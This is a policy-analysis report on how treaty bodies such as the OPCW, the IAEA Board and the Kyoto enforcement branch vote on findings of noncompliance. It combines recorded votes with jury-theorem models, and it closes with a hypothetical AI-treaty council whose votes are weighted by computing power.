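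Other governments want to avoid taking sides. Pakistan, which borders Iran, abstained in 2025, and a Foreign Office official told Dawn that this was its usual practice. FDD found that many states at the OPCW did not want to upset Russia or take a position in what some saw as "great power politics". FDD's *Two Years On, Syria's Suspension from the OPCW Was Beneficial* (2023) argues that states abstained from or skipped the 2021 vote to suspend Syria partly because they knew doing so would not change the result, and so avoided friction with both the American and Russian camps.

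### Who votes together

In a 2021 memo, FDD counted how often each OPCW member sided with Russia or abstained in 29 recorded votes. It classed a state as an adverse voter if the state sided with Russia in at least seven of the 15 conference votes or five of the 14 Council votes. It classed a state as a frequent abstainer if the state abstained in at least four of the eight conference votes or four of the 11 Council votes used for this category.

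On this basis, FDD identified 27 adverse voters and 38 frequent abstainers, nearly all of them members or observers of NAM. But 56 per cent of the OPCW's NAM members and observers fell into neither category, so membership alone does not reliably predict how a state will vote.

FDD openly wrote the memo to persuade Washington to lobby frequent abstainers, publicise their votes and build support for suspending Syria and eventually Russia. The memo's categories measure agreement with the United States and weight a vote on a routine budget the same as one on chemical attacks. The memo doesn't control for aid, trade or alliances, so it can show which states vote alike but not why.

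The 2023 update found that the number of adverse voters in the conference had fallen from 27 to 22, and frequent abstainers from 32 to 22. Officials close to the OPCW gave several reasons, including fewer votes forced by Russia, opposition to its war in Ukraine and more active Western lobbying. A comparison of FDD's two country tables also shows some governments moving towards abstention. South Africa sided with Russia in 12 of the first 15 conference votes but in none of the next eight, abstaining in five of them. India abstained in seven of the eight.

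The Trench breaks down the April 2021 vote to suspend Syria by region. In the Western group, 28 of 29 states voted yes. Among the 52 African members, 11 voted yes, one voted no, 16 abstained and 24 did not take part. No region cast more votes against than for. Sixty-four states had changed their position since the 2018 vote on attributing attacks, but only two, Botswana and the Philippines, switched from no to yes, and none from yes to no. The other 62 changes involved abstention or absence.

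Academic research on blocs in the two bodies is scarce, perhaps because the bodies have held few recorded votes and the IAEA Board meets in private. *International Responses to Iranian Nuclear Defiance* (Ogilvie-White, 2007) examines how NAM members responded to Iran's case at the IAEA, but not statistically. Researchers have far more votes to study in the UN General Assembly, but even there the results depend on how they treat abstentions. *Community Structure in the United Nations General Assembly* (2010) counts two states as agreeing when both abstain, just as when both vote "yes". Another method gives each abstention a value somewhere between "yes" and "no". A researcher who places abstentions close to "no" will find a much larger opposition than one who places them halfway.

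### The charge and the reply

Iran has called each recent IAEA resolution against it political. Before the June 2025 vote, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the proposed finding "legally flawed" and said it "lacks any legitimacy" (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*, 2025). Iran, Russia and China later called that finding "politically motivated and far-fetched" in a joint statement published by Iran's mission in Vienna (*China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

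Syria and Russia had said much the same at the OPCW in 2021. Syria denounced its suspension as a "propaganda tool", according to Daily Sabah's *Removal of Syria's voting rights shows body's commitment* (2021). Quinn and Masterson quote Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, as saying, "It is all about regime change." The charge also comes from outside the accused states and their allies. Rauf, a former IAEA official, complained in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (2024) of the Board's "rampant politicization, factionalism and lack of technical focus".

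Russia also objects to who makes up the majority. In June 2026 its ambassador in Vienna accused the sponsors of relying on "the numerical majority of Western states" (Ulyanov, 2026, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*). The list of votes on the 2025 finding in *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) partly supports him. Eleven of the 19 yes votes came from Western Europe, North America and Australia, and the other eight from Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, Georgia, Japan, Morocco, South Korea and Ukraine. The Western states made up less than a third of the Board, but so many others abstained that they could have outvoted the three opponents by themselves.

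After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, noted that about a third of the Board's members had opposed the resolution or withheld support (IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)). The figure is correct and supports his point that there was no international consensus. But about two thirds of the Board supported the resolution, and the records of India and South Africa suggest that few of the abstaining states thought Iran had complied. Iran could have made a stronger case about the 2025 finding, which nearly half the Board did not support.

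The sponsors reply that the Board relied on the inspectors. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they say that the Director General's reports document Iran's failures and that the IAEA Statute obliges the Board to report a finding to the Security Council. They add that the Board had delayed reporting for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. According to the summary in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the grounds for the finding were that Iran had not credibly explained uranium particles at undeclared locations or told the agency where nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone.

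Iran cites the same reports in its defence. Najafi argued that they contained no evidence that Iran had diverted nuclear material to weapons. This does not answer the finding in the resolution, which used the sponsors' standard and concerned Iran's failure to cooperate and account for material. Baghaei's claim that the alleged violations resulted from the attacks on Iran is an even weaker reply to the 2025 finding, because the Board adopted it before the attacks began. The claim is a stronger reply to the later complaints about access to bombed sites.

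### Similar cases, different treatment

Unequal treatment of similar cases would be stronger evidence of bias than a divided vote. The Board made no finding against Egypt or South Korea, an American ally, although both had done undeclared nuclear work. *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy* (Hibbs, 2010) reports that Iran's and Syria's supporters also attacked Amano's hands-off approach to Israel. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Board could not find it in breach of obligations that Iran had accepted. That is a good legal answer, but it won't satisfy governments that consider the treaty unfair.

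Iran, Russia and China also complained that the September 2026 resolution did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. Iran made a similar complaint in the 1980s, when Iraq bombed its unfinished reactor at Bushehr. The research group BASIC recounts that Hans Blix, then Director General, did not see sufficient grounds for an extraordinary Board meeting. The Board has since adopted several resolutions about attacks that endanger Ukraine's nuclear plants. Babel's *The US, Russia vote against IAEA resolution condemning attacks* reports that in 2026 the United States joined Russia in voting against one of these for the first time.

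Iran's defenders have changed sides as well. Russia and China supported reporting Iran before their recent opposition, according to the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune. So governments on both sides seem to vote partly according to their current foreign policy.

The clearest unequal treatment at the OPCW has favoured Russia. After the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, 45 states sent Russia formal questions in October 2021, received 235 pages of denials and took no further steps. Officials close to the organisation told FDD that there was "no appetite" to suspend Russia. Some governments feared that Russia would respond by producing chemical weapons without restraint, others thought its attacks less serious than Syria's, and Western states still preferred to keep it inside the system.

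These cases show that politics affects which states face a finding, but not that the findings were wrong. Syria's later disclosures support part of a verdict that Russia had called political. In Iran's case, the source of the uranium traces is still in dispute.

### What followed divided verdicts

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding. Ulyanov says that Israel used the resolution to justify the attack, and the joint statement goes further, saying the finding "paved the way" for it. The resolution may well have served as a justification, but Israel must have planned an air campaign of that size long before the vote. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* reports that a critical resolution had won 19 votes the previous November, so Israel could also have foreseen the result. The vote may therefore have influenced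 the timing, but the sequence alone cannot show that Israel would have held back without the vote.

The link between the finding and the loss of inspections is also weak. On the day of the vote, Iran announced that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade centrifuges at its Fordow plant, as DW reported. But Iran suspended cooperation with the agency only after the Israeli and American strikes, according to Arms Control Today.

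Ulyanov blames the Board's resolutions too, but his own account suggests the attacks mattered more. He notes that by the Board's March 2026 meeting, the agency had been able to work at every Iranian nuclear facility the strikes had not hit. The Board had passed another critical resolution four months earlier, and that vote had not ended this access. New attacks that began on 28 February put that access in doubt. Still, the finding may have made it easier for Iran's leaders to defend shutting inspectors out of the bombed sites.

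A larger majority has not made Iran more willing to accept a resolution. In November 2022 the Board voted 26 to two to criticise Iran, and Crisis Group reports that Iran's envoy called the text "political" and warned that it could affect cooperation. Iran responded in much the same way to the June 2025 resolution, which received 19 votes.

Who opposes a finding may matter more than how many do. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Russia and China were among the 27 supporters. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Russia and China, which can veto Council action, voted against the resolutions on Syria in 2011 and Iran in September 2026. Hibbs predicted that their opposition would keep the Council from acting on Syria. Arms Control Today considers action against Iran unlikely, although the 2026 resolution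 had only four fewer supporters than the one in 2006.

These comparisons cannot establish much, because the Board has made only five contested findings and strong evidence tends to produce both a large majority and firmer action afterwards. Measuring the effect of a divided vote would require similar cases with equally good evidence but different majorities, and there are none on record.

The OPCW offers some evidence that a divided verdict does not have to stop an organisation from working. Ahmet Üzümcü, its former Director-General, wrote in 2021 that divisions over Syria had worsened since he left office. Yet the Conference and Council held only 11 recorded votes in the two years after FDD's first memo, compared with 29 in the two and a half years before it. FDD attributes the drop to Syria's suspension, which gave Russia less reason to obstruct business on Syria's behalf. The decline in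 support for Russia after it invaded Ukraine may also explain the drop.

### Persuading states that did not vote yes

Sponsors can win over some hesitant governments by negotiating the text. After the 2005 finding against Iran, South Africa's representative, Abdul Minty, complained that the Europeans and Americans had ridden roughshod over others, which he called "dangerous". The sponsors of the February 2006 resolution accepted several amendments from the Non-Aligned Movement. That resolution won five more yes votes than the 2005 finding, though Iran's steps toward resuming enrichment probably helped too.

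Sponsors from several regions make it harder to dismiss a resolution as Western. In September 2026, 13 states, including Argentina, Chile, Japan, Lithuania, Peru and Romania, joined the original four sponsors. At least six more governments voted for the text without sponsoring it. But no sponsor came from Africa, the Middle East or South Asia, home to many of the governments that usually abstain.

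A stated standard of proof would help members see whether they disagree about the facts or about how certain they need to be. The OPCW's investigators use the standard "reasonable grounds to believe". In their April 2021 report on an attack in the Syrian town of Saraqib, they examined Syria's claim that terrorists had staged the incident and explained why they rejected it. Amano's phrase "very likely" did less to settle the argument because the Board had not agreed how likely a breach had to be.

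Hibbs suggests that an expert panel could draft a working definition of noncompliance, but he warns that a strict definition might prevent a finding in an unexpected case and might show a cheating state how far it could go. A treaty could reduce both risks by fixing the standard of proof while leaving the list of possible breaches open.

Keeping the technical report separate from the political decision also helps, but only if governments trust the people who write it. Many NAM members did not accept the IAEA's technical judgment on Syria, and several states that voted against suspending Syria at the OPCW questioned the legitimacy of its investigators. Publishing the evidence and reasoning lets governments that doubt the report check it. If a treaty body also published every explanation of vote, an accused state could not so easily claim all the abstentions as support. South Africa published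 its explanations, but the Board's closed meetings often leave outsiders to guess why a state abstained.

Some of the distrust concerns who gets to vote. Developing countries have argued over fair representation on the IAEA Board since before the agency existed, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP. As of September 2026, 12 IAEA members belonged to none of the regional groups from which the Board draws its members, so they could not hold a seat.

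## What voting theory says about wrongful and missed findings

The recorded votes show how governments divided, but seldom whether the majority was right. With a mathematical model, one can assume how well each member judges the evidence and calculate how often the council would condemn a complying state or miss a real breach.

### The jury model

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic model in 1785. A group of *n* members chooses between two answers, and each member picks the correct one with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a finding needs *q* votes, the chance that the group finds a real breach is

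P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from q to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* gives the chance of a false finding. Condorcet's theorem is that if *p* is above one half and a simple majority decides, a larger group is right more often and approaches certainty as it grows. If *p* is below one half, adding members makes the group worse.

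The table applies the formula to a council of nine with *p* = 0.8. Each cell gives the chance of finding a real breach, then the chance of condemning a complying state.

| Votes needed | Nine independent judges | Two of the nine always vote no | Two of the nine always vote yes | Nine judges relying on one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% / 2% | 85% / 0.5% | Over 99% / 15% | 90% / 10% |
| 6 | 91% / 0.3% | 58% / 0.04% | 97% / 3% | 88% / 10% |
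| 9 | 13% / almost 0 | 0 / 0 | 21% / almost 0 | 27% / 3% |

With nine independent judges, raising the threshold from five votes to six prevents most false findings of a violation and lowers the chance of detecting a real one by seven percentage points. Requiring all nine votes lowers that chance by another 78 points and prevents very few additional false findings, because hardly any remain at six votes.

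Two allies of the accused state who vote no whatever the evidence reduce detection by 13 percentage points when a finding needs five votes and by 33 when it needs six, because six of the other seven members must then agree. Two enemies who vote yes whatever the evidence raise false findings from 2 to 15 per cent under the five-vote rule, but only to 3 per cent under the six-vote rule. The better threshold therefore depends partly on whether the accused state has more such allies or more such enemies on the council.

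The effect of a voting threshold also depends on how well members judge. If 41 independent members, the size of the OPCW Executive Council, were each right 60 per cent of the time, a threshold of 21 votes would catch a real breach in 90 per cent of cases. The 28 votes that the Council requires would catch it in only 18 per cent. Adding members would lower that rate further, because the two-thirds threshold is higher than the 60 per cent of members expected to judge correctly.

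The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence. Council members mostly read the same inspectors' report, and if it misleads one member it will probably mislead the rest. In this column the report is right 90 per cent of the time and each member reads it correctly 87.5 per cent of the time, so any single member is still right 80 per cent of the time. But the council now condemns a complying state in about 10 per cent of cases, whether it needs five votes or six. Even a unanimity rule produces a false finding in 3 per cent of cases, compared with about one in two million when the nine members judge independently. If members share their evidence, a better report or a second independent source protects the accused state more than requiring an extra vote does.

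### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

Condorcet's model assumes that members vote as their own evidence suggests. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that under unanimity, even a rational juror who wants only a correct verdict may vote against their own evidence.

Suppose that one member of the nine-state council has private evidence that the accused state complied. Under unanimity, this member's vote changes the result only if the other eight all vote for a finding, so the member should decide how to vote by assuming that they do. If those eight voted on their own evidence, eight pieces of evidence indicate a breach and one indicates compliance. If each piece has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and a breach was as likely as not beforehand, the odds of a breach are more than 16,000 to one. The member should therefore vote yes,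 despite its own evidence.

The other eight can reason in the same way, but if everybody voted yes regardless of the evidence, the votes would contain no information. In the model's equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing only its own vote, members with evidence of a breach always vote yes and those with evidence of compliance sometimes do. If members consider the two errors equally bad, those on the nine-member council with evidence of compliance vote yes 75 per cent of the time. The council then condemns 13 per cent of complying states and finds 63 per cent of real breaches. A simple majority does better on both counts. Under majority rule, a member's vote matters only when the other eight are split four to four. An even split favours neither conclusion, so each member votes on its own evidence and the error rates remain those in the table.

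Unanimity remains the worse rule in this example even if members are more averse to false findings. If they regard a false finding as nine times as bad as a missed breach, a council that requires unanimity condemns a complying state in 0.6 per cent of cases and detects 36 per cent of breaches. Under a six-vote rule, those figures are 0.3 and 91 per cent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that enlarging the jury brings both error rates toward zero under majority and supermajority rules but not under unanimity. If members regard the two errors as equally bad, the false-finding rate under unanimity in this example rises toward 16 per cent as the council grows.

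The theory leaves out two features of real juries, as Coughlan pointed out in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. If acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror's vote matters both when all the others favour conviction and when they all favour acquittal, so the juror can no longer assume that everybody else saw signs of guilt. Coughlan identified conditions under which mistrials or limited communication make honest voting rational, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Members of treaty councils also talk, but no council needs a unanimous vote to drop a case.

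### The theory in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the prediction on groups of three and six people. The experimenters secretly chose one of two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with the colours reversed. Each subject privately drew a ball, which pointed to the right jar 70 per cent of the time, and the group then voted on which jar it was, with one answer standing for conviction. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed unanimity. Some also took a non-binding straw poll first.

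Many subjects voted strategically. Under unanimity and without a straw poll, subjects whose ball indicated innocence still voted to convict about a third of the time in groups of three and about half the time in groups of six. The theory predicts 31 and 65 per cent. The groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, but the theory predicts the opposite for groups of six.

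The gap between 50 and 65 per cent explains much of this. Under unanimity, one vote for innocence in a group of six is enough to prevent a conviction. If subjects whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict 65 per cent of the time, the group convicts an innocent defendant in 19 per cent of cases. If they do so 50 per cent of the time, it convicts in about 8 per cent. So the experiment supports the reasoning about individual voters better than the conclusion that unanimity endangers the innocent.

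The subjects also had a common goal, because they all earned more when the group got the right answer. A government, by contrast, may want a finding against a rival, or no finding against an ally, whatever the inspectors report. That gives it a reason to mislead the others, and Coughlan's defence of unanimity depends on honest consultations. Jurors in the model care only about the verdict, but a government's recorded vote can please or anger other governments even if it doesn't affect the outcome. The abstentions on Syria's suspension from the OPCW suggest that some governments consider whether their vote will affect the outcome. But they seem to do so to avoid friction rather than to correct for what the other votes reveal about the evidence.

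### When outvoted states have to obey

The jury models also assume that a verdict takes effect. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) studies organisations that cannot force their members to do anything. An outvoted government then obeys only if that serves it better than defying the vote.

In the version that Maggi and Morelli circulated in 2003, members face an endless series of yes-or-no decisions about joint action, which works only if all of them take part. Each action benefits everyone equally but costs some members more than it brings them, and nobody knows in advance who those members will be. If an outside power could enforce decisions, the best rule would nearly always be a majority of some size. Without enforcement, an outvoted member can refuse to take part and save itself a loss, *L*. The others respond by ending all cooperation, so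 it forfeits the benefit of every later decision. It obeys only if

L ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × U,

where *U* is the average benefit a member gets from each decision. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values the next decision compared with the present one. It is higher when governments are patient, when they expect to stay in office and when the organisation decides things often.

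Suppose that nine members each gain 6 from an action they favour and lose 6 from one they oppose, and that each is equally likely to be on either side. Under simple majority, each member gains 0.82 per decision on average, so outvoted members obey if δ is at least 0.88. Under unanimity, the average gain is only about 0.01, because nine members rarely all agree, but members obey at any value of δ because none has to act against its own interest. Raising the threshold from five votes to seven does not help, since an outvoted member still loses 6. The best rule that members will obey is therefore simple majority if δ is at least 0.88, and unanimity otherwise.

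Higher stakes favour unanimity. If opponents lost 60 instead of 6 on a rare issue, δ would have to be almost 0.99 for them to obey a majority. Maggi and Morelli conclude that some organisations do best with majority voting on routine matters and unanimity on sensitive ones. Their example is the European Union, which decides foreign and security policy unanimously. They also find that majority rule is easier to sustain among members with similar preferences, because each then has more to lose if cooperation ends. Payments from winners to losers also make majority rule easier to sustain.

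This model only partly fits a finding of noncompliance. A finding that merely states that a breach occurred needs no cooperation and is complete once the chair has counted the votes. The steps that follow a finding, such as readmitting inspectors or joining in sanctions, do need cooperation, so the argument for unanimity applies mainly to them. Maggi and Morelli similarly classify the WTO as a unanimity organisation only when it makes rules. They exclude its dispute system because it enforces rules the members have already accepted.

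The model also assumes that all members start out alike. A state that expects to be accused more often than others gets less from majority rule and has less reason to obey an adverse vote, or to join at all. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2022) studies self-enforcing rules for members of very unequal power and applies them to the United Nations.

### What organisations choose

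The rules states write into treaties partly match these predictions. In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) classified the founding rules of 266 organisations created between 1944 and 2005 as unanimity, majority or weighted voting, and estimated how an organisation's subject and size affected the choice. Majority voting was the most common. A focus on international security raised the estimated probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, which fits the idea that states want a veto when the stakes are high.

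Larger organisations, by contrast, were less likely to require unanimity. For organisations outside security and economics and without a major power among the founders, the estimated probability of a unanimity rule was about 50 per cent with five founding members, 25 per cent with 15, and close to zero above 40. Maggi and Morelli's model also predicts that organisations requiring unanimity will be smaller. But Blake and Payton give a simpler reason, that a veto in a large organisation leads to deadlock, and their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. For a weapons treaty open to every state, the security subject favours unanimity, while the potentially large membership favours majority voting.

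These data provide little evidence about findings, however. Blake and Payton record only one rule for each organisation, the original rule for regular business in the body where all members sit. For the IAEA, that body is the General Conference, but the Board makes the findings. They also count simple and two-thirds majorities together as majority voting, and they record written rules but not the custom of seeking consensus. Payton (2010) argues that states add consensus to a formal voting rule because those that expect to be in the minority press for it. Iran's complaint that the IAEA Board had acted "nonconsensually" is consistent with this.

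In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), the legal scholars Posner and Sykes surveyed the main voting systems and judged all of them unsatisfactory. They argue, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, that a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach but also makes it harder for a majority to exploit the rest. They attribute the systems' flaws more to the difficulty of the design problem than to great-power politics. Their solution is quadratic voting, which lets members buy extra votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. This could work for dividing costs or setting policy, where it matters how strongly each state feels, but it is poorly suited to questions of fact because the accused state and its worst enemy would buy the most votes.

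### The missing measurements

The results above are proofs about councils with given properties, and nobody has measured those properties in a real treaty council. The most basic property is how often a government judges a case correctly. To estimate it, researchers would need many cases in which the truth later came out, along with each government's honest opinion at the time. Such cases are rare, and abstentions make votes a poor record of opinions. Nobody knows how often governments misjudge the same cases either, though the table suggests this can matter more than the threshold.

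The share of accused states that are guilty is also unknown, and it strongly affects how much a finding can be trusted. Suppose one accused state in ten had broken the treaty. With nine independent judges, 85 per cent of findings would be correct under the five-vote rule and 97 per cent under the six-vote rule. If the judges all relied on the same report, about half of the findings under the five-vote rule would be wrong. Inspectors bring few cases, and usually after long inquiries, so the true share is probably much higher than one in ten.

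No treaty states how many missed breaches would be as bad as one false finding, and governments would surely disagree about the number. The discount factor is even harder to observe. A government's patience may change with an election, and a council may go years without a contested case, though its members also value the organisation's other benefits. A treaty body could start to fill the first two gaps by asking delegations for confidential estimates of the likelihood of a breach before each debate and comparing them with what later came to light, but with so few cases this would take decades.

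## Weighted votes and majorities in more than one group

Most of the rules described so far give each member one vote. Weighted voting gives states different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to their financial contributions. A concurrent majority keeps the votes equal but requires a majority in each of two or more groups.

States usually adopt these devices because a decision will cost some members far more than others. With equal votes, many governments that pay nothing can oblige a few to spend money or close factories. Giving those few extra votes protects them. A concurrent majority also protects them, while preventing them from running the organisation without support from the other members.

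### The Kyoto enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only for industrialized countries, and a body that decided by concurrent majority made findings of noncompliance. The UN climate convention's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2005) assigns this job to an "enforcement branch" of ten people with legal experience. The parties elect them, but they serve as individuals. One comes from each of the five UN regions, one from the small island states, two from industrialized countries and two from developing countries. The branch therefore normally has four members from industrialized countries and six from developing ones.

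According to Wiser (2001), in *Report to CAN on Compliance Section of Marrakech Accords*, industrialized countries in a group that included Japan, Canada, Russia and Australia insisted on an outright majority of seats, because only industrialized countries would face judgment. They lost in July 2001. Wiser, an environmental lawyer who followed the talks, describes the concurrent majority as a safeguard that should ease their fear of unfair or politically motivated decisions.

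The branch must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs three quarters of the members who vote yes or no, and a majority of those voting in each of two groups, the industrialized-country members and the developing-country members. If all ten members vote, three quarters means eight. Eight yes votes always include at least four of the six developing-country members, so the separate majority for that group has no effect. But they may include only two of the four industrialized-country members, which is not a majority. Two industrialized-country members can therefore block a finding, whereas under the three-quarters rule alone it would take three members of the branch.

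The accused state can send representatives to argue its case, but they cannot be present while the members draft and adopt the decision. A state found to have exceeded its emissions limit can appeal to the conference of all parties, but only on the ground that the branch denied it due process. The finding stands during the appeal, and overturning it requires a three-quarters majority of the parties voting, so even a state with many allies would struggle to undo it.

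### Greece in 2008

The branch's first case concerned how Greece measured its emissions. Expert reviewers had visited while responsibility for the national inventory was moving from a contractor to the environment ministry. They could not meet the staff who were taking over, and Greece did not explain clearly how the old team would pass on its knowledge. By early 2008 the ministry had handed part of the work to another contractor, which raised the same doubts.

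The reviewers' report reached the Compliance Committee on 31 December 2007, and the branch decided on 22 January to take up the case. It invited four outside experts, two of whom had been on the review team, and heard Greece on 4 and 5 March. Greece said it had clarified who did what and improved its capacity. The branch acknowledged the progress but wanted reviewers to return and examine an inventory that the new system had produced. On 6 March it adopted by consensus a preliminary finding of noncompliance.

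Greece sent a further submission in April and pointed to the timely delivery of its next inventory, but the members considered this insufficient. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) records that they confirmed the finding on 17 April by eight votes to one. Greece had to submit a plan within three months and lost access to the treaty's market mechanisms, including emissions trading.

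René Lefeber cast the one vote against. *Holding Countries to Account* (Oberthür and Lefeber, 2010) identifies him as a legal counsel at the Dutch foreign ministry. The decision gives no reason for his vote. Later that year the branch agreed that dissenting members could publish an explanation, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2008).

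The finding would have failed if one more industrialized-country member had voted against it. Lefeber, who voted against, was one of four such members among the nine who voted. If one of the other three had joined him, the result would have been seven to two, still more than three quarters, but the industrialized-country members would have split two to two.

Greece submitted its plan in July, and in October the branch asked for a revised one. Greece regained access to the mechanisms in November, less than a year after the case began.

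### How often the branch voted

The UNFCCC lists 12 cases before the enforcement branch, involving 11 countries. The branch did not find against every country. In June 2008 it held a hearing on Canada's registry of emission units and dropped the case the next day.

The table shows how the branch adopted five of its final decisions.

| State | Year | How the branch decided |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 2008 | 8 for, 1 against |
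| Croatia | 2009 | 9 for, none against, 1 abstention |
| Bulgaria | 2010 | Consensus |
| Ukraine | 2011 | Consensus |
| Ukraine | 2016 | Consensus |

Both contested decisions met all three tests, so requiring separate majorities did not change either result. The requirement may, however, have made industrialized countries willing to accept the system.

Croatia's case was mainly a legal dispute. The conference of the parent climate convention had let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions of 31.7 million, which would have raised its emissions limit. The branch held that this permission did not apply under the Protocol. Croatia complained in UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) that Slovenia and Iceland had used similar permissions without challenge. The branch had replied that equal treatment in the expert reviews was outside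 its mandate. Croatia withdrew the appeal in 2011 (UNFCCC, *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision*, 2011), so the conference never ruled on that complaint.

The branch worked under easier conditions than an arms control council would. Zahar, who has studied its caseload, notes that most cases concerned the design of national institutions and that states soon fixed the problems. Even in Ukraine's 2016 case, which involved its emissions limit, the branch found only a reporting breach. Ukraine's registry had been disconnected from the international log for a year, and the members concluded they could not determine whether Ukraine had exceeded the limit.

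The branch never judged a great power over its emissions, either. The United States did not ratify the Protocol. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in December 2011, before the branch could rule on its emissions. Canada expected to lose, and the requirement for a concurrent majority was apparently not enough to keep it in the Protocol.

A small body with a high quorum can also stall for ordinary reasons, such as an absence. The branch needs eight of its ten members present to make a decision. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Report on the meeting* (2012) describes a session that missed the quorum because one substitute member cancelled at the last minute, so members had to collect the missing votes electronically.

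### The ozone fund, the seabed, the IMF and Intelsat

Other treaties use similar voting rules mostly for decisions about money and policy. The fund that helps developing countries give up ozone-damaging chemicals has an Executive Committee of 14 states, made up of seven developing countries and seven donors. If consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of those voting and a majority in each group. The donors cannot win with the support of only three developing countries, even though ten votes out of 14 are more than two thirds.

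The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Its 36-member Council decides most questions of substance by a two-thirds majority, unless a majority in any of four "chambers" objects. Three chambers have four members each and represent large consumers of the minerals, investors in seabed mining, and exporters of the same minerals from land. The fourth consists of the developing states elected to the Council. Three states in the same four-member chamber can therefore block a decision. The 1994 agreement that created this system also reserved a seat for the United States, which has still not joined.

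At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a country's share of the votes depends mainly on its financial contribution. The most important decisions, such as changing those contributions, need 85 per cent of all votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block these decisions by itself.

The satellite organisation Intelsat began in 1964 with an American company, Comsat, holding about 61 per cent of the votes. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, voting shares on the board were based on each member's use of the satellites, but no board member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. The board could also decide an important matter regardless of weights if all but three of its members agreed, so Comsat could not block everyone else even with 40 per cent.

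| Body | Rule | Does it decide on breaches under this rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto enforcement branch | Three quarters, with a majority in each of two groups | Yes |
| Ozone fund's Executive Committee | Two thirds, with a majority in each of two groups | No, it decides on money; the meeting of all parties judges compliance |
| Seabed Authority's Council | Two thirds, unless a majority in any chamber objects | No, it can take a case to a tribunal, which decides |
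| IMF | Weighted votes, with thresholds up to 85 per cent | Yes, but most findings need only a majority of votes cast |
| Intelsat's board | Weighted votes, capped at 40 per cent | No, a separate assembly with one vote per state judged member states |

The IMF is the main example of weighted voting on breaches. In 2013 its Executive Board censured Argentina for supplying inaccurate figures on inflation and economic growth. The required majority rises with the penalty. Suspending a member's voting rights takes 70 per cent of all votes, and expulsion takes 85 per cent. The United States could block its own expulsion alone but would need help to block its own suspension. Intelsat's founders used weighted votes to run the satellites but equal votes to decide whether a government had broken the agreement.

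### An invented AI council weighted by computing power

An AI treaty could weight votes by computing power, because any limits would mostly affect the states that host most of it. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, the research group Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the capacity was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and the shares may have changed since. The council described below is invented and uses these figures only as a starting point.

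The council has eight members. The United States has 75 per cent of the votes, China has 15, and six other states divide the remaining 10 equally. A second version applies Intelsat's cap, which limits the United States to 40 per cent. The 35 points it loses are divided equally among the other seven members, which gives China 20 per cent and each of the other six 6.7.

A state's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its influence. In the European Economic Community of 1958, Luxembourg had one vote of 17, and a weighted decision needed 12. Every other member had two or four votes, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number and could never total exactly 11. Luxembourg's vote could therefore never change the result.

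The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote is decisive. With eight members voting yes or no, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. For each member *i*, one counts the winning combinations that would fail if that member switched from yes to no. If this count is *sᵢ*, the index is

βᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈).

An index of 100 per cent means that only this member's vote ever matters. If all eight members had equal votes, each would have an index of 12.5 per cent.

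| Weights | Votes needed | United States | China | Each of the other six | Smallest groups that can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By computing power | More than 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 | United States |
| By computing power | Two thirds | 100% | 0 | 0 | United States |
| By computing power | 85% | 49% | 47% | 0.7% | United States; China and one other |
| Capped at 40% | More than 50% | 61% | 7% | 5% | United States and China; United States and two others; China and five others |
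| Capped at 40% | Two thirds | 44% | 21% | 6% | United States; China and three others; all six others |
| Capped at 40% | 85% | 21% | 21% | 10% | United States; China; any three others |

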